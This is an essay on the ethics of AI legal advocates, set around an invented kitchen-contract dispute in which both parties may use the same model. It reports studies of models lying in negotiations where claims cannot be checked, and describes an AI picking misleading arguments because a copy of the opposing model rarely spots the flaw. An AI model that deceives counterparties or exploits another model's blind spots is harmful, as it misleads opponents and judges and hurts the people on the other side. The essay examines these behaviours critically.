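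Staying silent can still break the rule against false statements, because the official comment on Rule 3.3 treats some failures to disclose as misrepresentations. The same is true in a negotiation. If the contractor's AI writes that "all our paperwork was in order throughout", it has misled the owner even if it never mentions the licence.

*Spaulding v. Zimmerman*, a Minnesota case from 1962, shows how harsh this rule can be. David Spaulding, aged 20, was hurt in a car crash and sued. A doctor who examined him for the defence found a life-threatening aneurysm in his aorta, which his own doctors had missed. The defence lawyers did not tell Spaulding, who settled for $6,500. He learned of the aneurysm about two years later, at a medical check for the army reserve, and had surgery. A court cancelled the settlement because he had been a minor when a judge approved it, but the state's supreme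 court accepted that the defence lawyers may have had no duty to tell him.

Rule 1.6 now permits, but does not require, a lawyer to reveal a confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. Few people would want an AI advocate to be less humane. This exception does not cover a lapsed licence, which threatens only money. But if the contractor's site diary showed that the new gas line leaks, the AI should press the contractor to tell the owner that day, and should refuse to help hide the leak.

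### How much loyalty a client deserves

These rules reflect an old dispute about how far an advocate may favour a client over everyone else. Fried (1976), in *The Lawyer as Friend*, compared the lawyer to a friend with a limited purpose. He argued that lawyers may take more trouble over their clients, just as people may take more trouble over friends than over strangers, even strangers in greater need. In his view, if a client wins unfairly on a technicality, the legal system has done the wrong, not the lawyer. He made an exception for wrongs that the lawyer commits personally, such as lying to the judge or humiliating a witness.

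Fried's comparison of a lawyer to a friend fits an AI poorly, because the same chatbot may help both the contractor and the owner. But Fried also argued that the law gives people rights they often can't use without someone on their side. That argument applies at least as well to a contractor who can't afford a lawyer.

In *Professional Responsibility of the Criminal Defense Lawyer*, Freedman (1966) defended loyalty to clients by arguing that lawyers need the whole truth from them, and that clients won't tell it unless their lawyers keep it secret. In Freedman's example, an innocent man accused of robbery admits to his lawyer that he was near the scene. A nervous witness in glasses truthfully says she saw him there. Freedman concluded that the lawyer should cross-examine her to make her seem unreliable, because otherwise the man would have done better to lie to his own lawyer.

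That conclusion is disturbing, but one can reject it and still accept the point about secrecy. A contractor who expects the chatbot to report the lapse will leave the quotation out of the upload. The AI then can't warn the contractor, and the owner still doesn't find out. If AI advocates had a policy of disclosing such lapses, clients would soon stop giving them the documents that reveal them. The point is weaker where the other side already has the document, as the owner does here, but clients would have trouble knowing in advance which documents were safe to share.

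Luban (1988), in *Lawyers and Justice*, argued that a role can excuse conduct only to the extent that the institution behind it is justified. Luban found the usual defences of adversarial procedure convincing for criminal trials, where a defendant needs protection from the state. For civil cases, the best defence Luban found was that nobody has shown the alternatives to be better, which he thought too weak to excuse helping a client do serious wrong to someone else. Luban wanted lawyers to argue with such clients and sometimes refuse them.

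Simon's view is the most relevant to shared blind spots. In *The Practice of Justice* (1998), Simon held that lawyers should do what seems likely to promote justice in the particular case, by which Simon meant roughly the legal merits. A lawyer can leave the result to the two sides and the judge when both sides are well advised and the judge is well informed, but has to take more responsibility for the outcome when the procedure is unreliable. Two advisers who miss the same things make the procedure less reliable, so Simon's principle gives the contractor's AI a reason for disclosure that Fried's and Freedman's principles do not.

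Even under Simon's principle, it isn't obvious that the contractor's AI should reveal the lapse. Licensing laws exist to protect customers from incompetent builders. If the contractor was qualified and the renewal cheque arrived three weeks late, letting the owner keep $18,000 does little to serve that purpose. If the state had refused to renew the licence because the contractor's work was dangerous, denying payment would serve it. These facts also affect whether the owner's lawyer should raise the lapse. Luban might well criticise the lawyer for using a trivial lapse to escape a just debt, while Fried would allow it.

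The contractor's AI is in a poor position to tell these cases apart. It has only one side's papers, may be wrong about the exceptions, and doesn't know who advises the owner. Simon's answer to this kind of worry is that human lawyers make similar judgments on incomplete evidence. But a lawyer's misjudgment affects one client, whereas a model with a mistaken sense of justice may betray clients in every similar dispute. It is safer to let Luban's and Simon's concerns affect what the AI tells its own client. The AI can say that the owner seems to be paying for work the law doesn't oblige them to pay for, and that a settlement would be fairer and less risky.

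### What AI developers ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's published guidance, describes a case very close to the kitchen dispute, in which Claude negotiates for one person against another AI agent that may also be an instance of Claude. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party "without representing their interests", and should volunteer information that its own user would want. The contractor's AI should therefore give the contractor the warning, and be courteous and truthful to the owner without offering advice.

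Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive" anyone it deals with, but it may decline to share things. If the owner's agent asks whether the contractor had a licence throughout the job, Claude can decline to answer, but it can't falsely say yes. A refusal may reveal the answer, and a clever opponent will ask many such questions. An AI advocate could reduce this risk by declining a whole category of questions from the start, including those with harmless answers.

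This standard of honesty is higher than the one for lawyers. Under the comment on Rule 4.1, a statement about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily isn't a statement of material fact, so a lawyer whose client would take $12,000 can usually say that the client won't go below $16,000. Askell and colleagues rule out even white lies, so Claude would have to say something like "we are asking for $16,000". The client could lose a little money in a single negotiation as a result. But the other side has more reason to believe such an AI, which helps when the contractor's claim is sound.

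They also ask Claude not to do worse work than it can while implying that this is its best. So if two copies might save their clients money by both skipping an expensive search, Claude could suggest this to the contractor but couldn't do it without saying so. The constitution also acknowledges that copies of a model share weights, so their choices are correlated and a consistent mistake can add up. This gives an advocate a reason to look beyond its first answer, whichever client it represents. It is hardly a mandate to help the other side, given what the document asks of Claude in negotiations. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, so a specialised legal model may follow different guidance.

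OpenAI rewrote its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. That fits an AI advocate well, provided the task is clear. A contractor wants a partisan when asking the AI to write the case, but an objective answer that mentions the licence when asking whether the case will succeed.

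The Spec also supports warning the client. Under a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model may bring up overlooked consequences and help users reflect, but should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. So the AI should tell the contractor about the lapse, but should not withdraw the claim because it thinks a wiser contractor would.

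The Spec is less definite about disclosure. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care, one of the five values, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant professional norms. In a law firm, those norms would include Rule 3.3 and its duty to cite the statute, but they don't support telling the owner directly. The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), barred the model from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", with whistleblowing as an example. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the new one similar in philosophy, with the chain of command between OpenAI, developers and users fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to want its model to contact the owner on its own initiative.

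Neither company's text gives much guidance on how to give a warning. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers more and proposes wording for such documents, although its author calls it an exploratory note after a couple of days' work. Under that wording, the AI should point out options the user hasn't considered and openly raise important considerations, even ones outside the question. The bar for raising them falls as the stakes rise, and also depends on how receptive the user is likely to be. The user still decides, and the AI normally helps even if it disagrees.

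In one of the note's examples, a senator's aide asks which health bills could pass and would be popular at home. The suggested reply answers, then separately flags that a pandemic preparedness bill could matter enormously even though it is unlikely to pass or be popular. When the author tried the prompt on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, a couple of them mentioned the bill's impact, but only in passing. In another example, a chief executive asks whether to pause AI development. The chatbots mostly gave detailed strategic analysis and rarely questioned how the executive was making the decision.

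These are one person's impressions of a few answers, but the weakness they describe would hurt a client in a lawsuit. A chatbot asked for "the strongest case for payment" may write an excellent one without asking whether the contractor should sue. Under Forethought's approach, it would write the case and add that the licence appears to have expired during the job, which should be settled before filing. It would also suggest steps that favour the owner, such as offering to fix the hood, as long as it didn't disguise its concern for the owner as advice about winning.

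### One model, two clients

A law firm could not represent both sides of the kitchen dispute, as the chatbot does. Rule 1.7 forbids a lawyer to represent both sides of the same lawsuit, even if both consent, and Rule 1.10 generally extends a lawyer's conflicts to everyone else in the firm. It seems odd to let two copies of the same model take opposite sides when two partners in a firm can't.

One purpose of the rule is to protect confidences. Partners talk, share files and may learn things by accident. Copies of a model normally share no memory, so the contractor's copy can't leak the site diary to the owner's, but this depends on the product. Formal Opinion 512 warns about tools that learn from users' inputs and could later reveal them to others. It requires a lawyer to get the client's informed consent before putting confidential information into such a tool. A company that runs a dispute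 service for both parties may also keep both sets of files, even if the copies share no memory.

The rule also protects loyalty. A firm might go easy on the owner because the owner's restaurant group pays it more each year than the contractor does. A copy of a model gains nothing from the owner's subscription, but its developer earns money from it and trains both copies. If the developer taught them to go easy on one another's clients, or to favour business customers over individuals, keeping their conversations separate would not protect the clients. This is a conflict of interest, and the best safeguard is for the developer to publish its policy and let outsiders test it. The single rule discussed earlier, which applies equally to both sides, doesn't favour either client.

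Thinking alike is not by itself a conflict of interest. Two lawyers who learned contract law from the same professor may overlook the same defence, and nobody would disqualify either of them for it. Overlooking a defence is a problem of competence, which calls for a wider search and perhaps a second opinion. But a client can reasonably expect to hear about the risk. The AI can say that the other side may have the same tool, and so a similar list of arguments, without knowing which tool the other side uses.

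Applying Rule 1.7 literally would also produce absurd results. On the rough Texas figures, both lawyers would be using ChatGPT in about 15% of disputes between lawyers, and the rule would disqualify it in all of them. The rule would also reward a trick like that of some divorcing spouses, who consult every good lawyer in town so that the other spouse can't hire one. The contractor could open an account with each major chatbot on the day the owner stopped paying, so that the owner couldn't use any of them.

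## How arguing around the other AI can distort a dispute

Strategic distortion means choosing arguments for their effect on a predictable opponent rather than for their merit, so that the dispute ends worse than it should. An AI advocate can do this while obeying every rule about lying and disclosure. The contractor's AI has an unusual opportunity to do it because it can learn more about its opponent than most human lawyers have been able to. It can run copies of a likely model on the owner's papers and measure which flaws in an argument that model tends to miss.

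### Sound and unsound surprises

The landlord's certificate is a sound argument that the owner may not expect. If the owner did certify that the kitchen was complete and in good order, that is evidence about the hood, and it can help the judge decide better. The owner may have a good answer, for example that the certificate covered only the items the landlord paid for, and the judge then hears that too.

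Suppose the contract requires the owner to report defects in writing within 14 days, and the owner first complained about the hood after 20 days. The delay would bar the complaint, except that a schedule at the back of the contract exempts ventilation equipment. The contractor's AI has read the schedule and has also found that copies of the model, given the owner's papers, mention the exemption in only one run out of twenty. So it writes a confident paragraph about the 14-day limit and leaves out the schedule. Every sentence in that paragraph may be true, but the judge may refuse a deduction that the contract allows, in which case the owner will pay a few thousand dollars too much.

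One way to tell the two arguments apart is to ask whether the contractor would still use them if the owner's lawyer saw the draft a week early. The contractor would still want to use the certificate, even if it persuaded the judge a little less, but the argument about the 14 days would be worthless because it depended on nobody reading the schedule. An honest argument can also fail when the other side produces a fact that the AI didn't know. The argument about the 14 days is misleading because the AI knows the flaw and is counting on the owner's side to miss it. The rule against frivolous claims may exclude this argument, but it won't exclude one that is merely much weaker than it looks.

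Lawyers have always left the other side to find its own best answer, and defenders of hard advocacy will say that finding the schedule is likewise the owner's job. This works tolerably well when the other side has a fair chance of finding that answer. Here the AI advocate chose the argument because the chance was one in twenty, and it could use the same weakness against thousands of other opponents. If the advocate's notes recommend an argument because the owner's AI probably won't check the schedule, they show that the choice had little to do with merit. The same objection applies to wording a document so that the other side's software misreads it, which is deception rather than argument.

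Some evidence suggests that models deceive more when the other side can't check what they say. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models negotiate with one another in exercises adapted from business school courses, and used an AI judge, which was compared with human annotators, to score the transcripts for lies. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23.3% when the parties had several terms to settle and 50.4% when they negotiated only the price. For o4-mini-high, it rose from 6.4% to 46.8%. The researchers attribute the increase to price negotiators relying mostly on claims about costs, deadlines and rival quotes that the other party can't verify. Models that lied more than their opponents also tended to get a slightly larger share of the gains, about 2 percentage points for a typical difference in lying between the two sides. The owner could check the contractor's claim about the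 14 days, but that offers no protection if the owner's AI never looks at the schedule.

An AI can also mislead a judge in this way by accident. Suppose the contractor's AI comes up with 100 uncommon arguments, 20 of them sound, and asks a fresh copy to attack each one. If the copy finds the flaw in 72 of the 80 unsound arguments, 28 arguments survive, and 8 of those are unsound. The check is useful because it raises the share of sound arguments from 20% to 71%. But if copies tend to miss the same flaws, the owner's copy will probably miss most of those eight too. Surviving the check is therefore stronger evidence that the owner's copy won't find a flaw than that the argument is sound.

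### Choosing arguments because they are rare

An AI told to find arguments the other side will miss can easily end up ranking arguments by rarity, because counting how often an argument appears is simpler than judging its merit.

A Florida divorce case contains a good example, although nobody has shown that AI produced the argument. A lawyer who wanted the trial judge off the case argued that the judge had mocked her by mispronouncing her name. Her evidence was that an unofficial draft transcript misspelled it. *Domstol sågade advokatens ”AI-skräp”* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the appeals court counted nine misspellings of her name, but also 61 misspellings of nine other people's names, including 24 for the child's representative. Few opponents would have predicted her argument, and it did not help her client.

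One way to spot this habit is to ask the AI to rank its own arguments as a neutral judge would. If it opens the brief with the one it ranks seventh, it should be able to give a reason other than surprising the other side. Even if a judge can ignore a weak argument, the judge has to read it first and may trust the rest of the brief less afterwards. According to Wilkins, the Illinois judge complained that the lawyer who read out a chatbot's answers showed no sign of assessing whether the arguments "served his client's interests".

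The same preference for rare arguments can lead an AI to drop a strong argument because it is obvious. The owner cooks in the kitchen every night, and the owner's AI has surely prepared for that point, so the contractor's AI may prefer to use the space for a less expected argument. But a brief usually has room for both. Suppose the judge would accept the cooking argument 50% of the time, even after a prepared reply, and the certificate argument 30% of the time, and either would be enough to win. If the two are independent, using both gives the contractor a 65% chance of winning (1 − 0.5 × 0.7), compared with 30% for the certificate alone.

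Judges like short briefs, but the AI should shorten its brief by cutting weak points, not by leaving out the cooking on the assumption that the judge will think of it anyway. A dropped argument may also be lost for good, since appeals courts usually refuse to consider points that a party didn't raise at trial. An AI may have a good reason to leave out a standard argument, such as new evidence against it. The omission is worrying when the AI's only explanation is that everyone expects the point.

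### Mistaking its own habits for the opponent's

The contractor's AI can most easily predict the owner's case by writing that case itself. This works fairly well if the owner uses the same model with much the same papers, but if the owner has hired a specialist in building disputes, the draft shows only what the AI would argue in the owner's place.

The mistake can change what the client does. Suppose the contractor is fairly sure that the licence was renewed in time, and finding the proof would cost $200. With an even chance of winning $18,000, the claim is worth about $9,000, so the proof is worth its cost if the chance that the owner raises the licence is above 2.2%. Using the earlier figure of 2% for a copy of the same model, the contractor would not look for the proof, but at the full estimate of 6.5% it is clearly worth getting.

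A reader can recognize a forecast of this kind because the predicted arguments resemble the AI's own defaults, and because the AI writes that the owner "won't" raise something without saying who might be advising the owner. The AI can reasonably use its own output as one estimate among several, since a rough forecast is arguably better than none and the AI has no better starting point. But that doesn't justify leaving the client unprepared for every argument the AI wouldn't have thought of.

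Even accurate information about the opponent may not help. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each copy had private weights for how much each term mattered. In some conditions, one or both copies also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The researchers ran each condition 100 times. A score of 0 means a deal no better for that side than walking away, and 1 means its ideal deal.

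| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's average score | Seller's average score | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The seller's loss of 0.044 is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the seller gained anything. The copies had understood the list. By the middle of the talks, informed buyers identified the seller's main priorities with over 70% accuracy, and informed sellers also did much better than uninformed ones. The sellers then moved towards what the buyer wanted without getting much in return.

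The final price of a car depended far more on the first price named than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues also had both copies write down a trade before every offer, with one thing to give and one to get. The deals became no more efficient, and among informed copies the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%. In the kitchen dispute, an AI like this might correctly work out that the owner cares most about the hood, then offer to fix it without asking for prompt payment in exchange.

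### Going easy on a copy

A client whose opponent uses the same model might worry that the two copies will go easy on each other. One copy might hold back because it reasons, like Hofstadter's superrational players, that the other will make the same choice. Or training might have made it agreeable to everyone, including its copies.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) offers some evidence for the second explanation. Four open models played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 3 points a round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other player earned nothing. When asked only to name an action, the three larger models, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, cooperated with their own copies in every round of every run. The smaller Llama-3-8B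 almost always defected.

The three larger models cooperated as completely with one another as with copies of themselves, so loyalty to a copy does not explain the result. Against Llama-3-8B, their cooperation collapsed. The words on the options mattered more than the identity of the opponent. When the game's name was removed but the options were still called "Cooperate" and "Defect", the three cooperated between 89% and 100% of the time. When the researchers changed the words to "Circle" and "Square", the rates fell to between 36% and 52%. In six other dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral words, the rates were between 0% and 39%.

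The researchers also found a trace of this inside the models. A language model computes its answer in a series of layers, and one can read off which option is more probable at each layer. In Llama-3-8B, defecting was more probable for about three quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperating then swung up to 95%, and fell back to 39% at the last layer. With neutral words, the late swing disappeared.

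These are small, older models, and asking them to reason step by step made them defect much more often, so an advocate that thinks before it answers may be less affected. Still, the contractor should perhaps worry more about the wording of the prompt than about who is on the other side. An instruction to "resolve this cooperatively" could cost the contractor money against any opponent.

PieArena tests copies in a more realistic setting, in which two copies of a model negotiate a job offer with several terms. Zhu and colleagues ran 20 negotiations per model and calculated how much of the largest possible joint gain each pair achieved. Pairs of GPT-5 averaged 96.0%, compared with 87.4% for 23 pairs of business students. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 80.0%, or 90.3% with added software that made the model track both sides' interests and plan each round.

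These figures suggest that clients should be glad when copies get along, where a better deal leaves both clients better off. But neither client can judge from the joint gain whether its own share was reasonable, and two equally agreeable copies don't necessarily split things evenly. In the car sale, one model played both sides, yet when buyer and seller wanted different options, such as different interiors or warranties, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave way on the car model or interior didn't get a higher price in return. Some roles seem to make an AI more accommodating than others, and the client it represents in such a role gets a worse deal.

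This distortion would show up as an AI conceding more to its own copy than to a different opponent with the same facts and the same role. PieArena can't show whether this happens, because its results for copies come from one exercise and its rankings against other models come from three different ones. A client can ask for a quick, friendly settlement, but an AI should ask the contractor before giving up $500 to be agreeable, because the money is the contractor's.

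### From bargaining games to arguments

The experiments above are fairly close to settlement talks, in which the contractor might repair the hood in return for early payment, but much less like a hearing. In the experiments, researchers fix the payoffs in advance, nobody has to persuade a judge, and no position is right or wrong in law. Zhu and colleagues list the fixed payoffs and the restriction to two parties as limitations. A game can show a model conceding too much or lying about things that nobody can check, but not whether the model would choose the argument about the 14 days over the certificate, or whether a judge would notice the missing schedule.

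Results don't always carry over even from one negotiation to another. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gains when it haggled with trained business students over the price of a property. In a job negotiation with several terms, held just after the students had been coached for that kind of task, it took 46.2%, which was not significantly different from an even split. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) tested purpose-built negotiating programs in a simulated freight market. For a program trained only on isolated negotiations, the share that ended in a match fell from 62% to 16% when it had to compete for scarce customers. Nine language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs and won none, though the largest had only 72 billion parameters and one model kept running out of time.

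Public debate differs even more from these games, because the audience decides and one model may be writing for thousands of people on each side. If every copy avoids arguments the others are likely to make, readers may see more variety but less of the strongest case on either side, though none of these experiments measured that effect.

### Burying the other side in text

Bargaining games also don't involve a reader with limited time. In a lawsuit, the contractor's AI can produce forty arguments almost as easily as four, but the owner and the judge have to deal with all of them. A judge with an hour for the file can spend fifteen minutes on each of four arguments, but only ninety seconds on each of forty. The judge may well miss a flaw in ninety seconds that would be plain after fifteen minutes, so volume helps unsound arguments more than sound ones.

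In September 2026, three judges of Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal warned about this in the divorce case with the misspelled names. In their opinion, quoted in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026), they wrote that people can easily use AI to produce long and confusing documents that cause "delay, annoyance, and expense to the other side". They added that busy courts can "drown in a flood of filings that are difficult to navigate". The judges called the lawyer's motion frivolous and untimely, and gave her ten days to explain, without help from AI, why they should not punish her. According to Colliander, she replied with 82 pages, and in October the court referred her to the Florida Bar for possible discipline.

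She told Law.com that she doesn't use AI to generate court filings, but the court found that her reply avoided the question. The case is better evidence of what judges fear than of what AI did. Other judges have raised similar concerns. Mealey's *Panel Affirms $65K Attorney Fee And Costs Award* (2026) reports that in July a Florida appeals panel criticised the "nonsense" arguments in a brief by a woman without a lawyer and called AI-written briefs of this kind a "growing problem". Colliander also reports that the head of Austria's judges' association described 400-page filings that AI writes very quickly and people take far longer to read.

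A filing with this problem is easy to spot because it is far longer than the sum at stake deserves, doesn't say which arguments matter most, and gets longer when criticised. The other side can have its own AI read a long filing, but the owner then depends on a summary by a model that may pass over the same points as the contractor's, and the judge still has to decide. AI also lets people bring cases that they could not otherwise afford, as giga.law's *AI-Generated Legal Filings Creating Burdens for Court System* acknowledges, although one judge it quotes calls the problem "an existential threat to the federal courts". Access to justice is a good reason to let people use AI in court, but it doesn't justify having the AI file everything it finds, because a person without a lawyer needs the judge to notice their best point.

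Rules about invented cases do little to limit the volume of arguments. Courts have responded first to material invented by AI, which the researcher Damien Charlotin had found in more than 1,700 cases by July, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) explains that since June 15, Florida has required lawyers to certify that the rulings they cite exist and are cited accurately. A brief with forty weak arguments would meet that requirement if its citations were real and accurate.

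Judges can also restrict the person who files. In November, the Fourth District dealt with a disbarred lawyer who had filed more than 70 documents, many of them AI-generated, in a trial court since April 2025. *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026) reports that the judges told the clerk to reject anything more from him unless a lawyer in good standing signs it. That stops the excess filings, but the same order against someone who can't afford a lawyer would also block their good arguments.

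## Finding, checking and presenting uncommon arguments

An AI advocate can search widely in private and still present only a few arguments to the judge. It should start by asking the contractor what a good result would be. This takes longer than guessing from the papers, but the papers may not show that the contractor would accept $12,000 tomorrow or hopes for more work from the landlord. Either fact would change which arguments are worth finding.

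The AI also needs to know the forum's rules. In court, these include page limits, the deadline for new arguments and a lawyer's duty to cite certain law that hurts their own client. Negotiations have fewer rules, but timing still matters. *The legal profession's monoculture trap in the AI age* (Everhard and Nuara, 2026) describes clients who used AI to generate comments late in a negotiation and in one case nearly broke the deal.

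Anyone planning to use several AI products should also consider confidentiality. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) warns that case details sent to commercial AI providers may fall outside attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps a client's conversations with a lawyer private.

### Counting the default arguments

Next, the AI writes the contractor's case 20 times and the owner's case 20 times, each in a fresh conversation and without being told to look further. For the owner's case, it uses only documents the owner probably has. Repeating the task shows how often each argument comes up when someone asks once. A single list of 20 arguments would take less computing but wouldn't show this.

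Asking a model how common its arguments are can't replace counting how often it gives them. The title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) suggests that a model's description of a spread of answers can differ greatly from the answers it gives. According to a prompt given to one model in that study, the model had answered with the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the spread it was supposed to produce.

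Twenty runs are enough to separate common arguments from uncommon ones. An argument with a 10% chance of appearing in each run has a 12% chance of never appearing in 20 runs. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* used five runs per side, and with five runs that chance is 59%. But 20 runs are too few to measure how rare an argument is. If an argument appears in one of the 20 runs, its true rate could be from about 0.1% to 25%.

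The AI then groups the arguments. Broad groups are quicker to make, but narrow ones keep details that may decide the case. A workable test is to put two arguments in the same group if one reply would answer both. A defective hood and a breach of the fire code would need different replies, so they belong in different groups. An AI can do the first sorting, but a person should check the smallest groups, where one mistake can make a common argument look rare.

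Here are invented counts for the kitchen dispute.

| Contractor's case | Runs out of 20 | Owner's case | Runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work is finished and the price is due | 20 | The hood does not clear the smoke | 20 |
| The owner cooks in the kitchen every night | 19 | The job finished five weeks late | 20 |
| A poor hood justifies a small deduction at most | 17 | Fixing the hood will cost money | 16 |
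| The owner's late changes caused some of the delay | 8 | The delay cost the restaurant business | 9 |
| The owner reported the hood after the 14-day limit | 2 | The contractor ignored requests to come back | 2 |
| The owner certified the work to the landlord | 1 | The contractor's licence lapsed | 0 |

### Six ways to search more widely

Running the same prompt more times will mostly repeat the most common arguments. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that leading models often return to a few standard answers even when many others are valid. Raising the temperature is easy, but Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, cites evidence that it adds more incoherence than novelty.

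**Asking for a varied set** is the simplest method. Kim and colleagues found that it raised the share of unique supporting arguments in the newspaper debates from 9.1% to 22.9%, still well below the human rate. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured variety and quality together by adding up the quality scores of a model's distinct answers and dividing by the highest total possible for that number of answers. On open-ended requests, the best model scored 23.8% when it listed as many answers as it could and 18.5% when it gave one at a time. But quality fell as the lists went on, and single answers were better on average, so several short lists are probably safer than one long one.

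**Verbalized sampling** means asking a model for several answers with a probability for each. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give a prompt in *Verbalized Sampling* that requests five answers, either from the full range or only from those with a probability below 0.10. They attribute the lack of variety in models' answers partly to the people who rate answers during training, who tend to prefer familiar text. In their theory, when several answers are equally good, training raises each one's original probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results. If the power is 2, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%. Asking for several answers with their probabilities recovers some of the lost variety.

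In creative writing, verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly. Much of the gain may come from asking for a list. On a four-point scale, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. The advantage over lists was larger for poems and stories. The standard version of the method lowered quality somewhat, but less so in larger models. For questions with many correct answers, such as naming an American state, the method found more of them, and nearly all its answers were still correct.

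The stated probabilities don't predict what the owner's AI will write. In the test with American states, they closely matched how often each name appears in a large collection of training text, but models asked directly for a state kept naming California and Texas.

**Assigning perspectives** to a model has produced some of the largest gains in the variety of its ideas. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), Deng, Brucks and Toubia had 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o each suggest ten fitness products. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of exercise type, need served and product form, while the model's covered 89. When each session took on the perspective of a randomly chosen ordinary person, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, the model's ideas also covered 208.

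The model then explored less widely within each session because it stuck to its character. To counter this, Deng and colleagues had the model write ten short titles and revise them to be bolder and more distinct before developing them. With both methods, 83 sessions covered 240 combinations, compared with 196 for 83 people. The methods ranked in the same order with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but its unprompted first ideas were even more alike than GPT-4o's. The study did not measure the quality of the ideas.

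*Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured both the variety and the usefulness of Gemma 4's suggestions for unusual uses of everyday objects, such as a tin can. Perspectives chosen to be very different from one another increased variety by 78.8%, compared with 8.7% for random perspectives. They reduced usefulness by 5.1%, and 98.5% of the answers were still valid. Adding a prompt that pushed for creativity more than doubled the variety again, but usefulness fell from its original 4.30 to 3.38. In a lawsuit, it makes sense to choose the perspectives of people who would each open a different document first. For example, a licensing investigator would start with the contractor's quotation, and the landlord's accountant with the payments for the refit.

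**Arguing the opposite side** is a natural way to find flaws, though its effect on variety is unclear. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), six models could argue either side of an issue at close to full strength. The title of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) is a reason for caution, because a half-hearted attack may make the contractor's case look safer than it is. The AI can also play the judge. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), simulated questions from U.S. Supreme Court justices covered about 50% to 90% of the broad issues the real justices raised, depending on the part of the hearing. They did only about half as well on specific issues.

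**Using several models** may add little unless someone chooses them well. Liu and colleagues tested 18 open models and found that the two best overall models together scored 23.8%, the same as the best model alone. Software that predicted the best two for each question reached 26.7%, and perfect predictions would have reached 35.8%. In the newspaper debates, five models together covered about three quarters of the human arguments. However, each additional provider also receives the client's file.

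**Retrieving dissents and minority rulings** gives the model reasoning it may not produce on its own. A dissent is the opinion of a judge who disagreed with the result, and a minority ruling follows a rule that most courts reject. Neither usually binds the court, but both show that at least one judge took the argument seriously.

The evidence on whether retrieval in general increases variety is mixed. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found significantly more varied claims when models could look things up, but warned that the benefit may vanish if AI-written text fills the sources. In *AutoJourn* (2026), GPT-4o's opinions were slightly less varied with retrieval than with a good prompt alone. *DIVERGE* (2026) reports that simply combining retrieval with prompts for variety works poorly.

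None of these tests covered dissents. A search for "contractor unpaid defective work" will probably find cases about defective work, which the defaults already cover. The AI should also search for cases that contractors lost for other reasons, which could lead it to the licensing rules.

Most of these figures are for jokes, products and household objects, so they may not apply to law. For the kitchen dispute, attacking the draft and assigning perspectives seem the best methods to try first, because both can make the AI reread the papers. Suppose they produce nine arguments that did not appear in the first 40 runs. One is about the lapsed licence, and the other eight turn out to rest on misreadings of the papers or on another state's law.

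### Checking facts and law

Every argument needs a supporting line in a document and, if it relies on law, a source that someone has read. A second AI can check these quickly, but a person who opens the source is a more independent check. Everhard and Nuara point to a federal appeals court ruling that lawyers may not cite anything they have not personally read and verified.

A model's answers still need checking even when it has the right documents. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, experienced lawyers put 100 questions to a tool that had relevant briefs to draw on, and 66% of its answers had problems. Good writing can hide such problems. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), examiners praised the style of AI-written rulings that cited nonexistent statutes or misapplied real ones. Current models are probably better, but the same check would catch their mistakes. *Generating Legal Commentaries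 from Case Databases via Retrieval, Clustering, and Generation* (2026) describes a system that organised 4,555 German rulings into commentaries. An expert rated the best version 4.4 out of 5, but its main weakness was still matching statements to the right citations.

When the AI finds no authority for an argument, it should say so, as *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) recommends for research tools, and not offer the nearest case as a substitute.

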